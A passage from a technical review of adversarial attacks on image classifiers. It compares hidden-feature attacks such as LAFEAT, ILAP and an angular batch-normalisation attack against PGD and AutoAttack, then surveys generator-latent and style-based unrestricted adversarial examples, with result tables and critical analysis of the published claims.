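Dividing by the margin prevents the saturation that makes PGD fail on some models. With two classes, the correct class always leads by 1 after the division, so the wrong class gets a probability of $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27, whether the original lead was 2 or 200. The attacker has to hold the margins constant while computing the gradient. Otherwise the rescaled lead in the two-class case would be 1 at every point, and the gradient would be zero.

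An example with three classes shows how the hidden layer can change the direction of the search. The correct class is "frog", the output's margin is 2, the hidden classifier's margin is 0.5, and β is 0.5.

| Class | Output score | Rescaled | Hidden score | Rescaled | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frog | 8 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Dog | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

An attack on the output alone would mostly push the image towards "dog", the runner-up in the output. In the hidden layer the runner-up is "cat", which is also the runner-up after the two are mixed. The softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 0.17 and "dog" only 0.06, so the gradient mostly pushes the image towards "cat". The attack may therefore succeed with "cat" where pushing towards "dog" fails.

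When the hidden classifier misclassifies the image but the output is still correct, LAFEAT sets β to 0 and focuses that step on the output. This also avoids dividing by a negative margin, which would reverse the direction of the attack.

The step size at step $k$ of $K$ is

$$\eta_k = 2\varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{k}{K}\right)$$

In a 100-step run at the usual CIFAR-10 limit, the step size therefore falls from 16 brightness levels to 8 halfway through and about 0.16 at the end. Each update also includes momentum, adapted from Auto-PGD. The update weights the movement given by the gradient signs by 0.75 and the image's previous movement by 0.25, which reduces zigzagging.

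In the targeted runs, the attacker maximises $\log(e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j})$ for a wrong class $t$. The main version of LAFEAT makes one untargeted run and nine targeted ones for each of six values of β, with 100 steps per run, or 6,000 steps in total for an image that the model never misclassifies.

### Accuracy under PGD, AutoAttack and LAFEAT

Yu and colleagues attacked 20 published CIFAR-10 models on the full test set of 10,000 images. They ran PGD for 100 steps and took the AutoAttack figures from its public leaderboard in November 2020. The perturbation limit was 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. The table gives each model's accuracy under each attack, and the last column shows how much lower accuracy is under LAFEAT than under AutoAttack.

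| Defence | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | LAFEAT | Further drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mostly conventional adversarial training* | | | | | |
| Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) | 88.25% | 63.26% | 60.04% | 59.97% | 0.07 |
| Training with unlabelled images | 89.69% | 62.17% | 59.53% | 59.42% | 0.11 |
| HYDRA (pruned network) | 88.98% | 59.98% | 57.14% | 57.02% | 0.12 |
| MART | 87.50% | 62.55% | 56.29% | 56.13% | 0.16 |
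| Pre-training | 87.11% | 57.54% | 54.92% | 54.80% | 0.12 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 62.17% | 53.74% | 53.68% | 0.06 |
| Model from a study of overfitting | 85.34% | 57.24% | 53.42% | 53.34% | 0.08 |
| Self-adaptive training | 83.48% | 56.58% | 53.33% | 53.19% | 0.14 |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.50% | 53.08% | 52.98% | 0.10 |
| Model from the Robustness library | 87.03% | 52.32% | 49.21% | 49.11% | 0.10 |
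| YOPO | 87.20% | 46.15% | 44.83% | 44.73% | 0.10 |
| Fast adversarial training | 83.80% | 46.44% | 43.41% | 43.29% | 0.12 |
| *Other defences* | | | | | |
| MMA training | 83.28% | 47.29% | 40.21% | 39.84% | 0.37 |
| Level-set model | 81.30% | 79.83% | 40.22% | 39.81% | 0.41 |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 69.01% | 36.64% | 36.02% | 0.62 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 90.25% | 73.13% | 36.45% | 35.24% | 1.21 |
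| Sensible adversarial training | 91.51% | 59.93% | 34.22% | 33.39% | 0.83 |
| Stylised adversarial defence | 93.29% | 78.68% | 13.42% | 11.16% | 2.26 |
| Manifold regularisation | 90.84% | 77.68% | 1.35% | 0.22% | 1.13 |
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16% | 19.42% | 0.28% | 0.06% | 0.22 |

LAFEAT did better than AutoAttack on all 20 models, so its advantage probably isn't luck. But on the 12 mostly conventional models, the advantage is only 6 to 16 images out of 10,000, or 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points. The gains on four CIFAR-100 models are similar, at 0.07 to 0.17 points.

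On the other eight models LAFEAT gains more, up to 2.26 points. PGD was much weaker than AutoAttack on seven of these, all except MMA training, and left their accuracy 19 to 76 points higher. Most of that gap can be closed without attacking hidden layers, since AutoAttack uses only the network's output. Even FAB on its own, run for 100 steps, cut accuracy to 27.18% for the model with manifold regularisation and 19.14% for the stylised defence.

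The paper's summary column makes LAFEAT look much stronger than this because it subtracts the accuracy under LAFEAT from the accuracy each defence originally published. For manifold regularisation the difference is 77.47 points, but AutoAttack had already lowered the accuracy by 76.33 points.

Guo and colleagues write in their 2025 survey that LAFEAT achieved "superior success rates" against protected models compared with conventional attacks, but they give no figures. The claim is true if the conventional attack is PGD. If it is AutoAttack, the claim is technically correct but misleading for ordinary adversarial training. Among images that the TRADES model classified correctly before the attack, AutoAttack succeeds on 37.5% and LAFEAT on 37.6%. The difference is largest for the stylised defence, where the rates are 85.6% and 88.0%.

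Yu and colleagues also ran a much larger version with 1,000 steps and ten values of β, which can take up to 100,000 steps per image. It lowered accuracy by at most another 0.06 points on the mostly conventional models and 0.10 on the others. So on the conventional models, an attack with a different loss, a different step schedule and access to the hidden layers found almost nothing that AutoAttack had missed. This is good evidence that AutoAttack's figures for these models are close to what any gradient search can reach, though it can't rule out adversarial examples that gradient searches in general miss.

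### How much the hidden features contribute

LAFEAT differs from plain PGD in several ways, so its total gain doesn't show how much the hidden features contribute. Yu and colleagues therefore tested all 16 on/off combinations of four components: the hidden features, the rescaled loss, the shrinking steps and the targeted runs. They ran each combination on 14 of the 20 models and counted how many times it beat AutoAttack.

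| Other components in use | Wins without hidden features | Wins with hidden features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 |
| Rescaled loss | 0 | 4 |
| Shrinking steps | 1 | 5 |
| Targeted runs | 2 | 7 |
| Rescaled loss, shrinking steps | 5 | 8 |
| Rescaled loss, targeted runs | 2 | 7 |
| Shrinking steps, targeted runs | 3 | 7 |
| All three | 9 | 14 |

Hidden features help, adding between three and five wins in every row. Without them, the other three components together still beat AutoAttack on nine models, more than hidden features do with any two of those components. A win counts the same whether the margin is 0.06 points or 2.26.

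Yu and colleagues report that adding hidden features lowered average accuracy more than adding any other component. That average depends heavily on which models are included. PGD had overestimated accuracy by at least 19 points on seven of the 14 models, and a 70-point fall on a single model lowers the average by five points. The average is therefore weak evidence about conventional adversarial training.

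A test on a conventional model is more informative. Yu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-32-10 with seven-step PGD and ran untargeted attacks on it with and without hidden features. They trained a second network the same way, but also attached classifiers to its residual blocks and trained those adversarially along with the output.

| Training | Clean | PGD-100 | LAFEAT without hidden features | LAFEAT with hidden features |
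|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the output | 79.56% | 47.06% | 41.21% | 41.05% |
| PGD on the output and hidden classifiers | 83.53% | 47.17% | 41.50% | 41.26% |

On the ordinary PGD-trained network, LAFEAT without hidden features lowers accuracy by 5.85 points more than PGD does. Adding the hidden features lowers it by another 0.16 points, which is less than 3% of the total improvement over PGD. The rest comes from the better loss and search.

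Even 0.16 may overstate the benefit of hidden features, because some of it could come from trying more often. With hidden features, the attacker tries up to ten values of β on each image and keeps whichever succeeds. A fair control would give the output-only attack the same number of random restarts, but Yu and colleagues don't describe one. The same problem affects the table of wins, where "hidden features" also includes the search over β.

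The second network's extra training was meant to make its hidden features more robust. The network is four points more accurate than the first on clean images, but only slightly more accurate under the strongest attack, at 41.26% compared with 41.05%. With one network per training method, a difference that small could come from the random seed. The extra training didn't make hidden features less useful to the attacker, who gained 0.24 points from them on this network.

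Yu and colleagues also suggest that attacks on the output alone may overestimate the robustness of compressed networks, such as pruned ones, in which most of the weights are zero. They attacked four versions of a small WideResNet from HYDRA. On the unpruned version, accuracy under LAFEAT was 3.26 points lower than the published accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts. With 99% of the weights removed, the difference was 4.57 points. The experiment doesn't test their suggestion, because LAFEAT also has a better loss and step schedule, which could widen the gap in the same way without any hidden features.

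### Speed and worst-case cost

Yu and colleagues argue that LAFEAT is stronger than AutoAttack and uses less computation. Their main evidence is that LAFEAT needs at most 6,000 passes through the network per image, compared with up to 8,300 for AutoAttack. The small classifiers add at most 0.008% to the computation in each pass.

That comparison counts all passes equally. Every LAFEAT step needs a backward pass as well as a forward one to compute a gradient, but 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes are from Square Attack, which needs only forward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, LAFEAT's worst case is equivalent to 18,000 forward passes and AutoAttack's to at most 14,900, so AutoAttack takes slightly less compute on this rough estimate. The count for LAFEAT also leaves out training the small classifiers and choosing a block, which the attacker has to do only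 once per model.

They also compared how quickly untargeted LAFEAT, Auto-PGD on the logits ratio loss, and plain PGD succeed, allowing each up to 1,000 steps per image. On four models, including TRADES and the level-set model, LAFEAT often needed orders of magnitude fewer steps for the images it successfully attacked.

This is useful to someone who wants a few adversarial examples quickly, or who wants to expose a weak defence with little computation. It saves less when measuring robust accuracy, because every image that survives has to go through the full search. About 53% of test images survive on the TRADES model, so the main version must average at least about 3,200 steps per image there, even if it breaks all the others immediately.

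### Pushing a hidden layer further in one direction

Other hidden-feature attacks need no extra classifier. Intermediate-level attacks start from a finished adversarial example and exaggerate what it does to one layer. The best-known version is Intermediate Level Attack Projection (ILAP), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2019. The attacker first runs a simple attack, such as the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and records how the resulting image $x_{\text{adv}}$ changes the chosen layer:

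$$\Delta = h_l(x_{\text{adv}}) - h_l(x)$$

The attacker then searches the ε-ball for a new image that moves the layer as far as possible in that direction:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \langle \Delta,\ h_l(x') - h_l(x) \rangle$$

ILAP rewards moving the activations further in a useful direction, while the Latent Attack rewards similarity to a target. Suppose the first attack moves two activations by (0.3, 0), and the attacker is comparing two images that move them by (0.3, 0) and (0.6, 0.4). ILAP scores these images 0.09 and 0.18, so the attacker would choose the second. The Latent Attack, given the first attack's hidden state as its target, would rank the first image higher because its activations match the target exactly.

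Researchers developed ILAP for transfer attacks. *Batchnorm Allows Unsupervised Radial Attacks* (Ghose, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) explains that ILAP images built on a ResNet-18 fool other architectures, such as DenseNet, more often than the FGSM images they start from. ILAP can also beat FGSM on the ResNet-18 itself. These results are weak evidence about adversarially trained targets, which barely respond to images built on models without adversarial training.

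Ghose and colleagues wanted an attack that uses only the first part of the network and needs neither a starting example nor the correct label. Their method relies on batch normalisation, a common operation that shifts and rescales each activation to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. The squared length of a hidden vector with $d$ activations then averages $d$. If most vectors have squared lengths close to $d$, they lie near the surface of a sphere with radius $\sqrt{d}$, so the angle between two vectors is a natural measure of how different their images are.

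The attack tries to make the angle between the original and altered hidden vectors as large as possible, which means minimising their cosine similarity:

$$\frac{\langle h_l(x),\ h_l(x') \rangle}{\|h_l(x)\|\,\|h_l(x')\|}$$

The attack can't start with this measure, because the similarity is at its maximum of 1 when the two images are identical, so the gradient is zero. It therefore shortens the hidden vector for 20 steps, which also changes the vector's direction, and then widens the angle for 20 steps.

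Ghose and colleagues tested the attack on ordinary ImageNet models. They set the pixel limit after normalising the colours, so their limits of 0.03 and 0.1 correspond to only about 1.7/255 and 5.8/255 on the usual scale. The table shows the models' accuracy under attack.

| Model | Limit | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Angular attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 76.13% | 8.18% | 0.03% | 13.97% |
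| ResNet-50 | 0.1 | 76.13% | 7.10% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 0.03 | 72.94% | 5.34% | 0.09% | 72.91% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalisation | 0.1 | 72.94% | 3.51% | 0.01% | 61.66% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.03 | 81.07% | 45.5% | 21.8% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.1 | 81.07% | 35.1% | 5.7% | 16.7% |

PGD is stronger in every row, as expected, because it uses the label and the whole network. The angular attack is remarkably effective given that it uses neither. A company that publishes the early layers of its model as a feature extractor could make the finished system easier to attack, even if it keeps the final layers secret. When Ghose and colleagues removed batch normalisation, the angular attack had almost no effect at the smaller limit. It does work on vision transformers, which use a related operation, layer normalisation.

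The attack is much stronger when it can reach deeper layers. At the smaller limit, a ResNet-34's accuracy was 54.46% when the attack had access to the first eight of the network's 16 residual blocks, 6.40% with access to 12, and 5.2% with access to all 16. ILAP also works best in the later part of a network, and LAFEAT usually works best on the second-to-last block, but the Latent Attack did best with the first or second layer.

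There is little evidence on robust models. Ghose and colleagues adversarially trained three ResNets on equal numbers of FGSM, PGD and angular examples. At the 0.03 limit, the angular attack left the ResNet-50 with 22.6% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for FGSM. On the ResNet-18, FGSM was the stronger attack, leaving 22.6% accuracy compared with 38.9% for the angular attack. They don't report the networks' clean accuracy, which is needed to calculate a success rate. On Microsoft's public collection of robust ImageNet models, the angular attack lowered accuracy by an average of 6.8 points more than FGSM, and by at least 2.6 points more on every model and limit they tried.

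FGSM takes a single step, so it is a weak baseline. On the ordinary ResNet-50 at the larger limit, the angular attack beats FGSM by almost seven points but is still weaker than PGD. There is no comparison with PGD or AutoAttack on the robust models, so these results are not evidence that the published robust accuracies are too high.

Adding the angular loss to a PGD attack that knows the label helped on ordinary models. At the smaller limit, it lowered a ResNet-50's top-five accuracy from 8.08% to 6.20%. Nobody seems to have tried the combination on a robust model, where LAFEAT's results suggest the gain would be small.

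### Hidden-feature attacks since LAFEAT

Yu, Gao and Xu, who built LAFEAT, returned to hidden features in *LAFIT* (2024) as a tool for testing defences efficiently and reliably. But attacks that use hidden features haven't become part of the usual test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the standard tool, and none of AutoAttack's four components uses hidden features.

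No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a new hidden-feature attack with AutoAttack on the leading robust models, either. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the LAFEAT comparison has 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, nearly 14 points below the current RobustBench leader. It is unknown whether LAFEAT's advantage would still be about a tenth of a point on that leader.

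## Searching the latent space of an image generator

On conventional robust models, hidden-feature attacks find almost nothing that AutoAttack misses. Generator-latent attacks search a much wider range of images. The attacker changes the generator's code $z$, often a list of about 100 numbers, until the classifier mislabels the generated image $G(z)$. There may be no original image to stay close to, so the attack needs another way to keep the generated image in its class.

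Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, give unrestricted adversarial examples a formal definition. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that people can label, $o(x)$ the label they give and $f(x)$ the classifier's prediction. The unrestricted adversarial examples are then

$$\{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Unrestricted adversarial examples include every adversarial example that respects a pixel limit. They also include every ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong, so they can occur without an attacker.

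### The three-part loss

Song and colleagues used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Their generator also takes a class $y$ as input, so $G(z, y)$ should be an image of class $y$. The GAN includes an auxiliary classifier $c$, which predicts the class of an image.

The attacker chooses a source class $y_s$, which people should still see, and a wrong class $y_t$, which the target model $f$ should predict. Starting from a random code $z^0$, the attacker changes $z$ to minimise

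$$L = L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and

$$\begin{aligned}
L_0 &= -\log f(y_t \mid G(z, y_s)) \\
L_1 &= \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max\left(|z_i - z_i^0| - \kappa,\ 0\right) \\
L_2 &= -\log c(y_s \mid G(z, y_s))
\end{aligned}$$

$L_0$ falls as the target model assigns a higher probability to the wrong class, from 4.6 at a probability of 0.01 to 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

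$L_1$ keeps the code near its random starting point. Each of the code's $m$ numbers can move by up to κ without adding to the loss. With κ = 0.1, for example, a number that starts at 0.5 can rise to 0.6 without adding to the loss, while a rise to 0.9 adds $0.3/m$. Without this term, searches from different starting points might all end at the same picture.

$L_2$ penalises images that the auxiliary classifier no longer assigns to the source class. Together, $L_0$ and $L_2$ favour images on which the two classifiers disagree and the target model is wrong. This works only if the two classifiers have different weaknesses. An image that people read as a 7 could satisfy the loss if the auxiliary classifier mistook it for a 3, so people have to check the results.

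A second version of the attack also adds pixel noise, $\varepsilon \tanh(\tau)$, and optimises τ along with the code. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the noise never exceeds ε.

### Success against certified and adversarially trained models

Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote as its true class. The workers could reject an image that belonged to no class. As a check, the same procedure matched the known labels of real MNIST digits 99.6% of the time.

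They first attacked two MNIST classifiers that come with mathematical guarantees. One was Wong and Kolter's, for which no attack that changes pixels by up to 0.1 can succeed on more than 5.8% of images. For each digit, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier got wrong. The workers saw the intended digit in 88.8% of them, and in 86.6% for the other classifier. The rate varied a lot by digit, and for Wong and Kolter's classifier it was 96.3% for eights but 57.3% for ones. These results don't violate the guarantee, which covers only images within 0.1 of the certified ones.

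The next test used attacks meant to make adversarially trained models predict a chosen wrong class, with 100 images for each pair of classes. The noise and the PGD attacks had the same pixel limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other two datasets.

| Adversarially trained model | Clean accuracy | PGD success | Generator attack | Generator attack with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 98.4% | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
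| ResNet, SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, CelebA (male or female faces) | 97.3% | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

PGD's success rate is the share of test images it causes the classifier to mislabel. Whether that includes images the model already got wrong matters little, because clean accuracy is above 96%. The generator attack's success rate is the share of images, among those that already fool the classifier, that workers still assigned to the intended class. A rate of 85.2% therefore doesn't mean that the classifier fails on 85.2% of digits. Song and colleagues warn that the PGD figures are not directly comparable, since PGD was untargeted and limited to small changes. PGD's 59.9% success rate on SVHN also shows that the SVHN model was not very robust even before the generator attack.

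An attacker could instead run PGD with a larger pixel limit. Song and colleagues had to raise the limit to 0.31 for one of the two certified classifiers and 0.2 for the other to reach similar success. When workers saw an altered or generated digit beside a real one, they picked out the PGD images 92.9% and 87.6% of the time for the two classifiers, respectively, and the generator's images 76.8% and 78.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The generated digits were harder to spot, but most still looked artificial next to a real one.

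Most of the errors were specific to the network under attack, not the result of bad handwriting. Song and colleagues tested other classifiers on the images that had fooled Madry and colleagues' network and whose labels workers had confirmed. The same architecture without adversarial training got 95.1% of them right, and an adversarially trained ResNet got 93.7%. The noisy images fooled other classifiers more often. They lowered the accuracy of Wong and Kolter's classifier from 98.2% to 63.0%, though the noise alone could be three times that classifier's certified limit.

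### Why small pixel changes are poor preparation

Adversarial training teaches a model about the ε-balls around its training images, and a generated picture usually lies outside all of them. A small change to the code can also carry the picture a long way. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's pixels with respect to the code, a small change ζ gives

$$G(z + \zeta) \approx G(z) + J\zeta$$

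Suppose one number in the code shifts an object sideways, and raising it by 1 changes the brightness of 500 pixels by about 0.5. Raising it by 0.3 changes each of those pixels by about 0.15, or 38/255, nearly five times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

To first order, an attacker who can change each number in the code by η can raise the loss by

$$\eta\,\|J^\top \nabla_x L\|_1$$

Adversarial training shrinks the pixel gradient $\nabla_x L$ but does not affect $J$, the Jacobian of the attacker's generator. If the generator turns small changes in the latent code into large pixel changes, the product $J^\top \nabla_x L$ can be large even for a robust model. Song and colleagues make a similar argument with a linear score, in which small shifts from many numbers in the code add up.

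Large pixel changes defeat robust models regardless of how the attacker finds them, as Crawford and colleagues' test of PGD at 32/255 showed. A generator's advantage is that it can make changes that large without changing the class most people see in the picture.

### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Images of handwritten letters occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers often describe them as lying on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the image has pixels. Moving along the surface changes a letter's slant or thickness, while moving off it adds patterns that no real letter has.

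In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested where adversarial examples lie relative to the data manifold. They built a dataset of randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated letters A to J from 1,000 fonts. Because they knew exactly how each image was made, they could find the closest point on the manifold to any altered image. For PGD examples, that point was almost always the original image, which means the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. A rougher test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

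They then searched along the surface. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a code $z$, and the attacker looks for a small change to the code that raises the loss of the decoded image:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta} L\left(f(\mathrm{dec}(z + \zeta)),\, y\right)$$

The attack used η = 0.3 and an encoder and decoder trained separately for each class to keep the label from changing. Unlike Song and colleagues' attack, it started from a real test image. For example, it removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover. Successful changes were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples.

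An on-manifold adversarial example must also keep its true class. Writing $p(y \mid \tilde{x})$ for the true probability of class $y$ given the altered image $\tilde{x}$, the definition is

$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \ \text{ for all } y' \neq y$$

The second condition excludes a 5 that has turned into a 6, because the classifier would be right to call it a 6. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real photographs, so the class-specific decoders only approximate this condition.

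Stutz and colleagues regard these examples as ordinary generalisation errors, because an image on the manifold could turn up in a test set drawn from the same source as the training data. They tested this by training classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training data lowered both the test error and the on-manifold attack's success rate on correctly classified images. The success rate of ordinary PGD barely changed, except on adversarially trained models. Training on on-manifold examples also improved test accuracy, especially when training images were scarce.

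The link was strong for font letters and handwritten characters but weaker for pictures of clothing, where the decoder was less accurate. On CelebA faces, most of the supposed on-manifold examples didn't look realistic, so calling them generalisation errors is questionable.

A classifier with a low test error can still be fooled by an attacker who searches for its mistakes. Test error measures how often the classifier gets a random image wrong, but an attacker needs to find only one such image. Madry and colleagues' MNIST network classifies 98.4% of test digits correctly, yet Song and colleagues found 100 images that fooled it for each of the 90 pairs of digits. Their generator had also been trained on the test images, which gave the attacker information about real digits that the classifier's training did not include.

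### Changing an image's style

Searching over the whole latent code can change the object in the image. *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) tries to restrict the search to style, such as colour tone and the sharpness of outlines. Its encoder consists of the early layers of VGG-19, a standard image classifier. These layers are separate from the model under attack, so the method is a generator-latent attack even though the code consists of a network's activations.

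Work on style transfer, which repaints one picture in the manner of another, treats the mean and variance of each channel as its style. Xu and colleagues trained a decoder on pairs of images from the same class, teaching it to rebuild the first image with the channel statistics of the second. During an attack, the decoder stays fixed and the attacker changes each activation $B$ in channel $c$ to

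$$e^{\tau^\sigma_c}(B - \mu_c) + e^{\tau^\mu_c}\mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the channel's mean. The first exponential scales the spread of the activations around the mean, and the second scales the mean. In untargeted attacks, both factors must stay between 2/3 and 1.5. If a channel has activations of 1, 2 and 3, scaling the spread by 1.5 and leaving the mean alone gives 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The attack tries to preserve the content by keeping the order of the values and their relative gaps the same. A second loss penalises decoded images whose activations differ from the intended ones.

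The table gives accuracy on all test images under untargeted attacks. The "decoder alone" column shows the effect of encoding and decoding an image without changing its style.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Decoder alone | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's method, CIFAR-10 | 77.84% | 41.43% | 77.35% | 7.05% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.97% | 54.02% | 84.01% | 8.64% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising, ImageNet | 51.25% | 12.50% | 54.00% | 1.25% |

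The style attack succeeds on about 91% of the images that the first model classifies correctly before the attack, 90% for the second model and 98% for the third. PGD succeeds on about 47%, 36% and 76%. Xu and colleagues say they attacked 1,000 ImageNet images, but the 1.25% figure probably comes from a sample of a different size, since 1.25% of 1,000 is 12.5 images.

The pixel changes are far outside the usual limits:

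| Model | Largest pixel change, PGD | Decoder alone | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry's method, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Feature denoising, ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The style attack changes at least one pixel by about 69 levels out of 255 on the first model and 219 on the third. On ImageNet, most of the change comes from the decoder, which can't rebuild a photograph exactly. The decoder alone moves an ImageNet image by a Euclidean distance of 44.67, compared with 54.89 for the style attack and 9.24 for PGD. Accuracy doesn't fall when the decoder is used alone, so a large pixel distance is not enough to fool the model, and the direction of the style change must matter.

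In one study, 110 participants saw an original and an altered image for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the altered image 41.9% of the time, not far below the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference. But participants judged realism, not class, so the result doesn't directly confirm that each altered image kept its label.

Xu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on style attacks, using CIFAR-10. They don't say whether these success rates include images the model misclassified before the attack.

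| Training | Clean accuracy | Style attack success | PGD success (4/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 100% | 99.6% |
| PGD | 78.1% | 94.0% | 44.2% |
| Style attack | 82.4% | 73.3% | 92.7% |

Each kind of training helps mainly against the attack it trains on. Style training helps less against style attacks than PGD training does against PGD attacks, but the style-trained model had only 25 epochs of training, while the PGD-trained model had 100.

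### When the robust model does worse

A normalising flow is a generator made of invertible steps, so decoding an encoded image returns it exactly, without the decoder's reconstruction errors. In *Semantic Perturbations with Normalizing Flows for Improved Generalization*, Yüksel, Stich and colleagues (2021) used a flow called Glow to attack CIFAR-10 classifiers. They encoded each test image, took three gradient steps to raise the classifier's loss while keeping the code within a Euclidean distance of 1 from where it started, and decoded the result.

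| Training of the classifier | Accuracy, random code changes | Accuracy, adversarial code changes | Clean accuracy lost to the adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 58.8% | 38.2% |
| PGD | 76.9% | 36.2% | 57.3% |
| Random code changes | 94.1% | 71.2% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial code changes | 94.6% | 76.4% | 20.8% |

The PGD-trained classifier did worse than the ordinary one, and its lower clean accuracy doesn't explain the gap. The last column gives each model's drop in accuracy relative to its clean accuracy, so it excludes errors made before the attack.

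Against an ordinary classifier, the adversarial code changes shifted the most affected pixel by 0.44 on average, or about 112 levels. Random code changes shifted it almost as far, by 0.41, but lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 4.8%. As with the style attack, the drop in accuracy depended much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

Yüksel and colleagues don't explain why PGD training made the classifier more vulnerable. One possibility is that robust models rely more heavily on outlines and large shapes, which a flow can alter but pixel changes limited to 8/255 mostly can't. Some of the images may also have changed class. The flow learned without labels, so only the limit on the code kept an image in its class, and the evaluation did not use human labels. The flow's images scored much better than PGD's (3.65 against 23.61) on the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard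 measure of similarity to the training images, but this measure compares whole collections and can't show whether an individual image kept its class.

Training on examples made by adversarially changing the latent code raised the classifier's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 96.6%. This supports Stutz and colleagues' view that such examples are closely related to generalisation errors. When Yüksel and colleagues repeated the training with the type of generator Stutz and colleagues used, clean accuracy fell to 94.2%, perhaps because that generator reconstructs images less accurately.

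*LADDER* (Zhou, Tsang and Yin, 2022) also reports adversarially trained models that did worse than ordinary ones. Its latent code is the input to the classifier's last layer. The method fits a linear boundary between two classes in that space, moves an image's features towards and across it, and uses a generator to turn the new features into an image. The classifier then processes that image from the first layer, so the measured errors come from real inputs rather than hidden states that no input could produce.

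Zhou and colleagues tested five models trained on other attacks. All five were less accurate than the ordinary model on SVHN and CelebA, but three were more accurate on MNIST. The table compares the ordinary model with the PGD-trained one. Its last column, calculated from the two before it, adjusts for differences in clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under LADDER's attack | Clean accuracy lost |
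|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.13% | 69.78% | 29.6% |
| MNIST | PGD | 90.79% | 67.65% | 25.5% |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 93.85% | 42.48% | 54.7% |
| SVHN | PGD | 87.75% | 39.12% | 55.4% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | Ordinary | 91.40% | 83.85% | 8.3% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | PGD | 89.55% | 75.35% | 15.9% |

After accounting for clean accuracy, the PGD-trained model is clearly worse only on CelebA. The two models are nearly equal on SVHN, and the PGD-trained model does slightly better on MNIST.

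The training was also much weaker than usual, because Zhou and colleagues retrained each model on a fixed set of 2,000 to 4,500 adversarial examples instead of generating new ones at each step. On MNIST, two of the five models kept only 1% to 2% accuracy under white-box PGD, so they were hardly robust. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that some pictures near the boundary are ambiguous even to people. The normalising-flow result is better evidence that PGD training can increase vulnerability to latent changes, but it comes from one dataset and one architecture.

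### Generator searches in 2025 and 2026

The attacks described so far date from 2018 to 2022, and their targets were all far less robust than today's leading models. Some newer attacks replace the GAN or flow with a diffusion model, which builds an image by removing noise in many steps. Others keep the GAN and change how the attacker searches.

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, search without gradients, so the attacker only needs the classifier's output probabilities. Their algorithm starts with a population of random codes, combines and mutates the best ones, and repeats this for 400 generations. The more successful of their two scoring rules was

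$$1 - |p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}| + 1 - p_k$$

where $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and $p_k$ is the probability of the class the generator was asked to draw. The score is high when the classifier hesitates between two classes and gives the intended class a low probability.

With this rule, 35% of the MNIST images generated during the search fooled the classifier, as did 75% of the CIFAR-10 images. The evolutionary search found 523,273 such images on MNIST, and a simpler local search with the same budget found 410,017. The number of successes per class ranged from 1,698 for the digit 9 to 108,399 for the digit 3.

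These percentages count every image the search produced, including any that the classifier would have misclassified without a search. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all the images, but they describe no labelling study, and there were millions of images. A rule that rewards classifier uncertainty between two classes may well also favour images that people find ambiguous. Both classifiers had ordinary training, so the results don't show how well the search works against robust models.

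Reznik and colleagues' evolutionary search of BigGAN, from 2026, did use robust classifiers, but it didn't measure how often an attack succeeded.

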